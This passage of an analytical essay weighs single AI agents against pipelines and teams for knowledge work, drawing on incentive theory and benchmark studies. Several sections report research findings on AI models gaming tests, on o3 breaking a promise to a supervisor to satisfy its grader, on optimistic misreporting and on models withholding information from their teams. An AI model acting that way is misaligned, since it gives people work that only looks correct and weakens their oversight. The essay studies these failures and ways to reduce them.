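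In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano lists unpredictable demand as one of three things that strengthen a bundle of tasks, as when a routine customer-service call turns out to involve a serious problem with the caller's account. His co-author Yanhui Wu visited a large customer-service company in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. It still relied on human agents to notice what customers weren't saying outright and to avoid embarrassing incidents. A senior manager said separating these tasks from the routine ones would require too much switching between AI and people.

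Bundles are also stronger when doing one task makes a worker better at another, which is how Trammell explains why programmers debug their own code. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Finally, bundles are stronger when it is hard to tell who contributed what to a joint result. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and it proves to be wrong, clients and regulators want someone they can hold responsible.

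Accountancy has both kinds of bundle. Clerks who record transactions and reconcile ledgers do work that is easy to separate, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their numbers to fall by 6% over a decade. Accountants interpret tax law for a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on, and the bureau expects their numbers to grow by 5%. Garicano also points to travel agents, whose numbers have fallen by more than 60% since the dot-com boom, when customers began to book online. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies have risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average, and he attributes this to the remaining agents doing more valuable work.

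These cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it. The bureau's figures are forecasts, and average pay at travel agencies would have risen without any raises if the lowest-paid agents were the ones who left. The reasoning also risks being circular, because it is easy to call a bundle strong once the job has survived. A proper test would measure how hard tasks are to separate before AI arrives, then see which jobs get narrower. In a July 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano acknowledged that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

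In the same talk, he argued that the real threat to workers is the separation of their tasks. If coordination gets cheaper, he expects AI to take over more of each job until little of it remains. Demirer and colleagues agree that cheaper hand-offs favour narrower jobs, but in their model AI also makes broad jobs cheaper. Both accounts depend on the cost of passing work between people, or between people and AI, which neither he nor Demirer and colleagues measured.

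If copies of one AI model did all the work, a firm could easily satisfy two of Garicano's reasons for keeping a job whole. An instance with every skill the job needs can handle an unexpected problem without passing the customer to anyone, and it can use what it learned in one task when it does the next. Someone would still need to take responsibility, but that could be a person who signs the finished work, as an accountant signs an audit. The firm would then have one long chain of AI steps with a human check at the end.

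## What goes wrong when each stage is judged by its own measure?

A firm that checks only the finished work can ask whether it does what the customer wanted. If the firm divides the job into stages, it also has to decide after each one whether the unfinished work is good enough to pass on. Nobody can tell yet whether a quarter of a report will be useful, so the firm needs a local metric, a measure of that stage alone that stands in for the value of the finished product. One example is the number of sources the researcher found.

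A stage's own measure sometimes captures almost everything the next stage needs. De Prony's calculators, for example, could judge a returned sheet by whether its numbers were right. In most knowledge work, the next stage also needs things that are hard to test for, such as sources that answer the question. Someone who does the whole job doesn't need such a test, because she finds out that a source is weak when she tries to use it.

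### Effort moves to what the firm measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Let m be the contractor's hours on the measured part (finishing on time) and u his hours on the unmeasured part (care). His pay is

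β + αx

Here β is a fixed fee, x is a measure of timeliness that rises with m, and α is the bonus rate.

In the model, the contractor's burden depends only on his total effort, m + u, so an extra hour is equally burdensome wherever he spends it. He therefore divides his time between the two parts only if both pay the same. Care earns no bonus, so he spends all his hours on speed if α is positive. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should set α to zero and pay a fixed fee. The contractor still works, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it.

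Suppose a worker will happily work 40 hours for a fixed fee, and the result is worth $10 × m × u, where m is the hours he spends on speed, which is measured, and u is the hours he spends on care, which is not. If he splits his time evenly, the job is worth $4,000. A bonus for speed might persuade him to work 50 hours, but if he spent them all on speed, the job would be worth nothing.

The effect is milder if extra hours on the measured part only partly displace the rest. If each one takes k hours from the unmeasured part, and the measure is exact, the best bonus per measured hour is

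α = Bₘ − kBᵤ

Bₘ and Bᵤ are the values to the employer of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured parts of the job. If Bₘ is $50, Bᵤ is $80 and k is ½, the best bonus is $10, even though the measured hour is worth $50. If Bᵤ is $120, the best bonus is −$10, so the employer would do better to discourage the measured activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to paying teachers by test scores, which may draw teachers' effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her classes the answers to a statewide test.

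An AI model may learn to work towards a score, even though its instances earn no wages and have no reason to save themselves effort. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and the score can include only what the developers measure. A model trained this way may also work towards the score when a firm sets its own test.

### Four passes and a wrong report

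Suppose a supermarket chain wants to know whether to launch a loyalty card. The card will pay for itself if it makes customers spend at least 8% more. Four copies of one model prepare a report, and each must pass a reasonable test.

| Stage | Test | What the copy delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | At least ten published studies, each with a figure for extra spending | Two studies that followed the same customers before and after they got a card (2% more), and eight that compared cardholders with other customers (20% more) |
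| Analysis | A second calculation gives the same average | An average of 16.4% |
| Drafting | Under 500 words, with a clear recommendation and figures that match the analysis | "Cards raise spending by 16%", with advice to launch |
| Checking | Every figure matches a source or a calculation | Approval |

The report is wrong because people who already spend a lot are more likely to get a card. The eight comparisons would show a difference even if the card changed nothing. The two better studies suggest an increase of 2%, so the chain will lose money.

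Nobody lied, and every number is correct. The researcher found the two good studies first, then added eight more because the test required ten. This is a mild case of specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal or test while missing its purpose. The analyst received ten percentages and no reason to distrust eight of them. The drafter described a difference between groups of customers as an effect of the card, which made the report shorter and clearer. The checker compared the report with the same table of percentages.

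The chain could add a rule that every study must follow the same customers over time. But whoever wrote the test would have had to foresee the problem, and only two studies would qualify. If the test still required ten, the researcher would have reason to interpret the new rule loosely.

A single agent can make similar mistakes. *Compiled Agency* (2026) studied coding agents that acted as researchers on game-playing programs. The agents measured results honestly but wrote optimistic abstracts, and they tested their work on cases they already knew. Each condition had only one to ten runs. Giving one agent the whole job removes the tests between stages, but the agent can still work towards the final test.

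### How often do models pass a test without doing the task?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, such as whether a database could join two tables and whether it could group results. Hidden tests combined these features, as the written specification required.

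The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

Zhao and colleagues overstate their case by treating the whole gap as evidence of gaming, since an agent could try to build a working database and fail. *OWE-Bench* (2026), another engineering test, notes that such gaps can also come from harder hidden cases, differences in scoring or chance. It examines seven tasks where visible scores were an especially poor guide to hidden ones. In five, the main failure was that the agent hadn't tested its work on cases like the hidden ones. Whatever the cause, the firm gets parts that pass their own tests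 but don't work when combined.

To isolate gaming, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed some tests in *ImpossibleBench* to contradict the written task. They told agents to follow the task, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. When they changed one expected result in the tests for large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, compared with 2.9% on short, self-contained problems. These rates are approximate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and had to drop 54 of the 348 large-project tasks in one version and 66 in the other, because the altered test files were broken.

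An impossible test is also an extreme case, since most stages can pass their tests honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) therefore distinguishes what a model does when no honest solution exists from how often it cheats when one does.

Results for newer models are mixed. On a set of impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview had a gaming rate of 37.5%, or 20% when the prompt discouraged gaming, compared with 45% and 37.5% for the earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. But METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.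 The true rates may be higher than the detected ones, since both AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describe their figures as lower bounds.

Work can also pass a local test and fail later even when no one games the test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, work through 280 chains of twenty programming requests. Each request went to a fresh conversation that received the code earlier ones had left but no memory of them, a setup that closely resembles a pipeline of copies. The agents wrote their own tests and submitted the work when they thought it was finished, while hidden tests checked whether it was correct.

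On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains ended with everything working. Requests that followed an undetected mistake failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same requests did on the human developers' code. Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of requests when no earlier request was still failing and 61% when three or more were.

Passing work between copies did little harm when the earlier work was correct. When the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, the models extended it almost as well as they extended human code, with an average difference of one point. This suggests that the quality of the check at each handoff matters more than the number of handoffs, at least in programming, where the code contains much of what the next worker needs.

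### The same habit in every copy

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow their grader, the automated process that scores their work in training, when it conflicts with the people they are supposed to serve. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise.

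The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in its training broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across fourteen coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on neutral matters, such as which quotation marks to use. How they chose between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

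These versions had no safety training, and o3 is an old model, so the rates don't describe current products. An office test also differs from a grader in training. But a model that treats the two alike may work to pass a stage's test even when it knows the customer wants something else.

Copying makes such a habit an all-or-nothing risk. Suppose a test has a weakness that one in twenty people would exploit. With fifty people, the firm should expect two or three bad pieces of work. If it instead uses fifty copies of a model that has a one-in-twenty chance of having the habit, and the copies all behave alike, it will probably get no bad pieces but may get fifty. The average is the same, but fifty bad pieces are far more likely with the copies. But if the copies have the habit, an inspector who knows what to look for will find it in the first piece of work.

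The inspector should preferably not be another copy, because correlated errors weaken checking as well as voting. Other models may not be much better inspectors. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 pieces of finished code, half of them wrong. Their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, while the other three, which were stricter, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code.

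The models also tended to fail on the same projects, partly because some requests were harder for all of them. On the first attempt, all ten failed on 16% of the chains. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have failed on fewer than one chain.

### Judging only the finished work

A firm could drop the stage tests and judge every stage by how the product turns out. The supermarket chain would then learn after a year that the card had lost money, but it still wouldn't know which stage to change, which is Wentworth's credit assignment problem.

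Korotkova and Lukyanov (2026), in *Task Architecture and Learning from Coarse Performance*, calculate how much an employer learns from such overall results. In their example, a project has two tasks and succeeds only if both are done correctly. A strong worker does each task correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, and the employer initially thinks the worker is equally likely to be strong or weak.

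| What the employer sees | Chance that the worker is strong |
|---|---|
| The project succeeded | 80% |
| The project failed | 30% |
| One task was right and one was wrong | 40% |
| Both tasks were wrong | 10% |

The overall result doesn't show whether a failed project was a near miss or a complete mess. By one standard measure (how far the employer's estimate moves, on average, from its starting point), seeing only the overall result loses a sixth of the information. With six tasks, it loses about three-quarters. Even a strong worker then fails at 74% of projects, so a failure lowers the employer's estimate only from 50% to 43%.

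An employer doesn't necessarily learn more about a worker by giving them one stage of each project instead of both. If someone else does the other stage, a failure may be that person's fault. If that person gets their stage right 80% of the time, the employer learns less from two projects in which the worker did one stage of each than from one project in which the worker did both.

If all the stages use copies of one AI, the employer has one unknown ability to learn about instead of several. So in this model, the employer can learn as much about the copies' ability from the finished work as if one copy had done everything. But the employer still can't tell from the finished work which stage's instructions need to change.

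Tracing the work in detail on a random sample of projects helps with both problems. In the two-task case, Korotkova and Lukyanov prove that tracing half of the projects is always enough to make a whole project more informative about a worker than a single stage. An audit can also use a different standard from the everyday test, so passing the test is no longer enough. Korotkova and Lukyanov leave out this benefit because they assume workers behave the same way however the employer judges them.

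### Letting a stage refuse work

The supermarket's analyst could have sent the ten studies back as unsuitable if it had received them and had the authority to reject them. Cuadron and Gupta tested a simple version of sending work back. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The average share of chains that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59%.

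The repairs added between 47 and 294 model calls to each chain. They also raised the share of chains in which something that had worked stopped working, by 3 to 9 percentage points. For two of the models, one message naming the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without explanation.

The agents tolerated a few mistaken rejections. When the researchers rejected one in ten correct pieces of work at random, the share of completed projects fell by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them lost most of the gain. Rejections in this experiment otherwise came from reliable hidden tests, whereas the stricter AI reviewers rejected about half of all correct work. A later stage is therefore useful as a check mainly if it can try the work out, for example by running the program.

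A stage should also be able to refuse its instructions. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and report that a task was faulty, GPT-5's rate of cheating on large projects with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. With this option, the supermarket's researcher could have reported that only two suitable studies existed instead of adding eight bad ones.

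However, each refusal sends work back to an earlier stage. If that happens often, the stages become reciprocally interdependent, and the firm loses the one-way flow that made the job look suitable for a pipeline.

### Rewarding a step for its foreseeable value

Developers can also change how they train the model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-stage job in which a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed.

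Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the first stage, writing tests, with the reward from the second, writing the program. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the program then scores 0.6, for a total of 1.5. If easier tests score 0.8 and the program then scores 1, the total is 1.8, so training favours the easier tests. In the experiment, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

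MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. In the example, thorough tests now earn the higher reward, 0.9 against 0.8. The model that Farquhar and colleagues trained this way scored lower on its own tests than the ordinarily trained model, but it wrote better programs.

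The overseer's estimate has to be based on judgement rather than on seeing what happens next. In another experiment, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding whether to grant the loan. When the researchers approved the first step based on the decision a fixed model then made, nationality influenced the decisions again. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by rewarding each stage when the next one succeeds.

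MONA also doesn't prevent gaming within a single step, such as writing a program that works only on the cases in the tests. It can reduce performance, because a useful step gets no credit if the overseer can't see why it helps. The experiments with language models had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to program badly so that training had something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers should monitor those systems more closely instead.

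They do advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A firm could follow that advice without training a model. If one person can judge the supermarket's research and analysis together, but can't judge the research from a list of studies alone, the firm should combine the two stages.

### Hiding the test or explaining the purpose

A firm can make a test harder to game by hiding it. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks, because tests help an honest worker find mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the ordinary tasks, but stopped only some of the cheating.

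Telling an agent what matters takes only a few tokens, but the effect varies. Zhong and colleagues compared loose instructions with strict ones, which told agents to point out faulty tests and not to write code just to pass them. The table shows how often GPT-5 cheated when the tests contradicted one another.

| Type of task | Loose instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems | 92% | 1% |
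| Large software projects | 66% | 54% |

Similar instructions would probably have helped the supermarket's researcher, because someone who has to find out whether a card makes people spend more has a good reason to question a comparison between cardholders and everyone else. The analyst and the checker would have needed the studies as well as the purpose, because the table didn't show how the percentages were obtained.

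A model that has learned to follow its grader may not act on the overall purpose even when it knows it. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty but broke its promise. Srinivasan and colleagues found diffusion of responsibility in teams of copies, so each stage may also leave the overall purpose to the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest redesigning the jobs instead. They find that a firm should give the easiest tasks to measure to one worker and the hardest to another, even if the two workers are identical. It can then reward measured results in the first job without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. For the supermarket, one instance could do the research, analysis and drafting, and a person who understands the decision could judge its argument as a whole. Another instance could check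 the arithmetic and references, where an exact test captures nearly everything that matters.

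## Do teams of AI agents outperform one agent on the same budget?

Working in a team can help an agent by narrowing its context but hurt it through hand-offs, so only experiments can show whether teams do better overall. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the best of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agents and the teams all had the same tools and task instructions.

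In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated one another's answers. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, and its agents also messaged one another directly. The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

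| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 80.8% more often than single agents. On crafting tasks, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70%. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

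The transcripts suggest that the results differ so much because the financial team divided its work by subject, while the crafting team divided its work by stage. A financial team might have one agent study regulation and news, another the company's filings, and a third its operations. These subjects are separate, so the agents can work on them at the same time. In the crafting task, a single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory.

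### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations of AI model, arrangement and task set. On combinations held back from the fitting, it explains 37% of the variation in success rates, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. The AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explain 36% by themselves, so measures of coordination add little. The statistical model is better at ranking arrangements, with its top-ranked arrangement proving best in 87% of held-out cases, against 20% for random guessing. However, it predicts success rates poorly on a completely new set of tasks.

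The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did. Teams rarely helped when one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues call this threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle in the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Their data include exceptions. Decentralised teams raised the success rate on office tasks from 63% to 66%, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time.

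Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model of debate that could explain why good agents gain less. Suppose a share p of the agents have the right answer. In each round, a wrong agent has a chance a of correcting its answer, and a right agent has a chance b of switching to a wrong one. The share with the right answer then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

Suppose a fraction p of agents are right before a round of debate, which corrects a fraction a of the wrong agents and misleads a fraction b of the right ones. Debate then raises accuracy only if p is below a/(a + b). If a is 20% and b is 10%, the threshold is 67%, so a round of debate raises accuracy from 50% to 55% but lowers it from 80% to 76%. Accuracy falls in the second case because debate misleads 8% of all agents and corrects only 4%.

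### What a 17-fold amplification of errors means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, so they do not mean that independent teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers.

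The difference in final results was much smaller. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53%, and centralised teams failed at 54%. The amplification figure alone didn't predict success, though a high figure was associated with worse results on tasks that single agents did well.

There is still some evidence that a central checker helps. Agents in independent teams left out something established earlier 24.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams. But misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what occurred 1.8% of the time in centralised teams and 12.4% in the more elaborate hybrid teams.

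### Why equal budgets matter

A team usually uses more compute than a single agent, and the extra compute alone can raise a score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues, averaged over fourteen combinations of model and test. One agent answering once got 67.0% right. A vote among five agents' first answers got 74.7%, but when the five debated, they got 71.5%. The gain over one agent therefore came from having five attempts, and the debate lost part of it.

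The difference in spending can be large. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts by one agent, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in an attempt. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question (r = ½), a debate uses as many tokens as twenty attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents given repeated attempts or an equal budget. The audit counts a team's win only if the single agent used at least as many resources as the team, and a loss only if the single agent used no more than the team.

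By this standard, the losses that Kim and colleagues found for teams are more convincing than the gains. They describe the budgets as equal, but they matched them by limiting total steps. Single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams and nearly the same success rate, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. The teams therefore did worse at crafting despite using more tokens, and the extra tokens may explain part of their gain on financial analysis.

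Extra spending also makes a well-known early success harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research test. One question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The lead could give different companies to different subagents, while a single agent searched slowly and never finished.

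Anthropic reported that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams about fifteen times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. A team can be worth the extra cost, especially since parallel work cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%, but these results don't show that a team makes better use of each token.

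The result also depends on the task. *CuriousTogether* (2026) found that a single agent scored highest per token at answering questions, while teams scored highest per token at writing stories and reducing stereotypes.

### A pipeline with the same thinking budget

Most of these teams worked in parallel, so their results provide little evidence about pipelines. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested a true pipeline on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the wife of a building's architect was born. A planner split each question into ordered steps, a separate worker did each step and passed notes to the next, and a final agent wrote the answer.

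Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They gave every arrangement the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows the average share of correct answers for a single agent, the pipeline, and a debate in which two agents answered separately and then criticised each other.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Pipeline | Debate |
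|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, none of the arrangements could do much useful reasoning. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent did best on average. The debate nearly matched it as the budget grew, but the pipeline stayed about four points behind, so a larger budget did not make up for splitting the question into steps.

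Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. If a pipeline could answer correctly from its notes, a single agent with the full context could write the same notes and then give the same answer. The best possible single agent is therefore at least as good as the best possible pipeline.

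But real agents don't always use their context that well. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the pipeline was right on 72. When only the pipeline was right, it had usually considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates. When only the single agent was right, the pipeline had often drifted away from the question. In 23 of those cases, the pipeline had found the right answer but left it out of the final response.

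When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the pipeline, but at 70% the pipeline was clearly better. The pipeline never did better when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. Office files are more likely to contain irrelevant material than random words, so these results give only limited support for using a pipeline to deal with clutter.

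The experiment is limited because the agents had no tools, the questions were short, and the models didn't have to use their full budget. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's single agents often stopped thinking well before the limit. But when they removed the limit and tried several versions of Gemini, the single agent still usually did slightly better than the pipeline.

Dividing work by role can save tokens. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), a single agent used roughly four times as many tokens as a team, because its prompt contained the instructions for every role. With the model o4-mini, the single agent scored 93.2% and the team 90.4%. A firm might save tokens and keep the single agent's higher score by having one agent load each role's instructions only when it needs them.

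A firm could also measure the effect of hand-offs on its own work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes a test in which agents reconciled a ledger. In paired runs, the same agent either continued or handed over to a new one. The loss at a hand-off, combined with the rate at which single agents failed on longer jobs, predicts how long a job must be before a series of agents that each do five steps outperforms a single agent.

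### How many agents?

Brooks's warning about adding people to a project also applies to adding agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to thirty-two agents build eight web applications, such as a shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to around eight agents, which Wu and colleagues call the efficient team size, and rose in larger teams.

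But this measure doesn't show that eight agents are better than one. Every team built the same application, so the firm pays for the total number of tokens, which rose throughout. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens for planning, 10,000 for each agent, and another 1,000n² for coordination among n agents. Tokens per agent are then

64,000/n + 10,000 + 1,000n

This is lowest at eight agents, mainly because more agents share the planning. But eight agents use 208,000 tokens in total, compared with 75,000 for one. The larger team is worthwhile only if it finishes sooner or does better work, and this part of the study didn't measure speed or quality.

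Wu and colleagues did measure quality when they tested a version of Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and several specialists. On five applications, the team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, but the team used about 2% more tokens and took 34% more time. In another comparison, the team completed 84% against 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that divides software work among roles, but used four times as many tokens. The Claude Code comparison is closer to an equal budget, but five applications are too few to conclude much from a 3.7-point difference.

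Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)¹·⁷² for n agents. The number of pairs in Brooks's worst case grows a little faster than that. One agent took about 7 turns per task, and their formula predicts 157 for a team of ten. On smaller jobs, even two agents may be too many. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) reports that one and two agents had similar pass rates in fifteen tests of agents that operate microscopes, but one agent used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test.

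### How teams fail

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues published a list of fourteen ways agent teams fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* gives the three broad groups they belong to: poor specification of the job, misalignment between agents, and verification failures.

In a clear case of poor specification, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system told subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage" without saying who should cover what. One investigated the car industry's chip shortage of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The missed messages in Paliskara and colleagues' group orders are an example of misalignment, and the untested sepsis programs are an example of failed verification. Better models should write clearer instructions, but a lead still can't include information about the job that it doesn't yet have.

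Anthropic warned in 2025 that most coding had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research did, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Teams have since become an ordinary product feature. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes the teams added to Claude Code in February, in which a lead agent delegates to others that work in parallel and communicate.

Teams of agents don't always do better than one agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (June 2026) reported that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. More capable models don't always cooperate better, either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible group result, while groups running the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by sharing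 information, yet several capable models withheld it. o3 and o3-mini are now old, and the Mythos 5 groups in Anthropic's later experiments were much better at combining what they knew.

### Newer models and better places to divide the work

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. It argues that a job should be divided only where a single link connects the earlier work to the later work. The paper's system, SAIGE, looks for such places during the job instead of fixing the stages in advance. When it finds one, it starts a subagent, which retrieves earlier results as it needs them. The parent agent waits for the subagent to finish, so the process is closer to a pipeline than to parallel work.

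The table shows the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna. Yuan and colleagues also tested three existing team systems, and the third column shows the best score any of them got on each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best existing team | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| Building software from a description | 54.1% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Research reports | 52.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
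| Everyday tasks | 62.3% | 67.2% | 74.4% |

The single agent still did best on command-line work, while SAIGE did best on research and everyday tasks. DeepSeek's results were similar, except that SAIGE narrowly beat the single agent at building software. Anthropic's 2025 distinction between research and coding therefore still seems useful, although dividing software work hurt performance only slightly when SAIGE chose where to divide it.

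Yuan and colleagues reported token use but did not hold it equal between the systems. On the research reports, SAIGE read 4% fewer tokens than the single agent but wrote almost three times as many. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, SAIGE and the single agent cost about the same at full prices. With large discounts for repeated text, the single agent would be cheaper. On everyday tasks, SAIGE gained 12 points while reading 5% fewer tokens and writing about a third more, so extra spending is less likely to explain that gain.

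These results make the 45% threshold look less general. SAIGE helped on research and everyday tasks even though the single agent scored above 50% on both. The scores aren't directly comparable, because graders gave credit for parts of a task, whereas Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that a capable agent won't benefit from help.

Stronger models have surpassed the older success rates. Single agents averaged 34% on Kim and colleagues' command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 77% on a later version of the test. How the gap between one agent and a team will change is less clear, because better models can keep track of longer jobs, which favors a single agent, but can also write better hand-offs, which favors a team. The data processing inequality will still hold, but it matters less if the hand-off contains everything the next agent needs.

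Even with the newer models, SAIGE did best with a modest number of agents. Neither a larger pool nor letting subagents start their own subagents consistently improved the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds that the case for teams is strongest when the agents really differ, for example in their models, permissions or sensors. Copies of one model can have different permissions, so a firm might still have one agent prepare a payment and another approve it, even if a single agent could do both more cheaply.

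## How did the largest AI projects divide their work?

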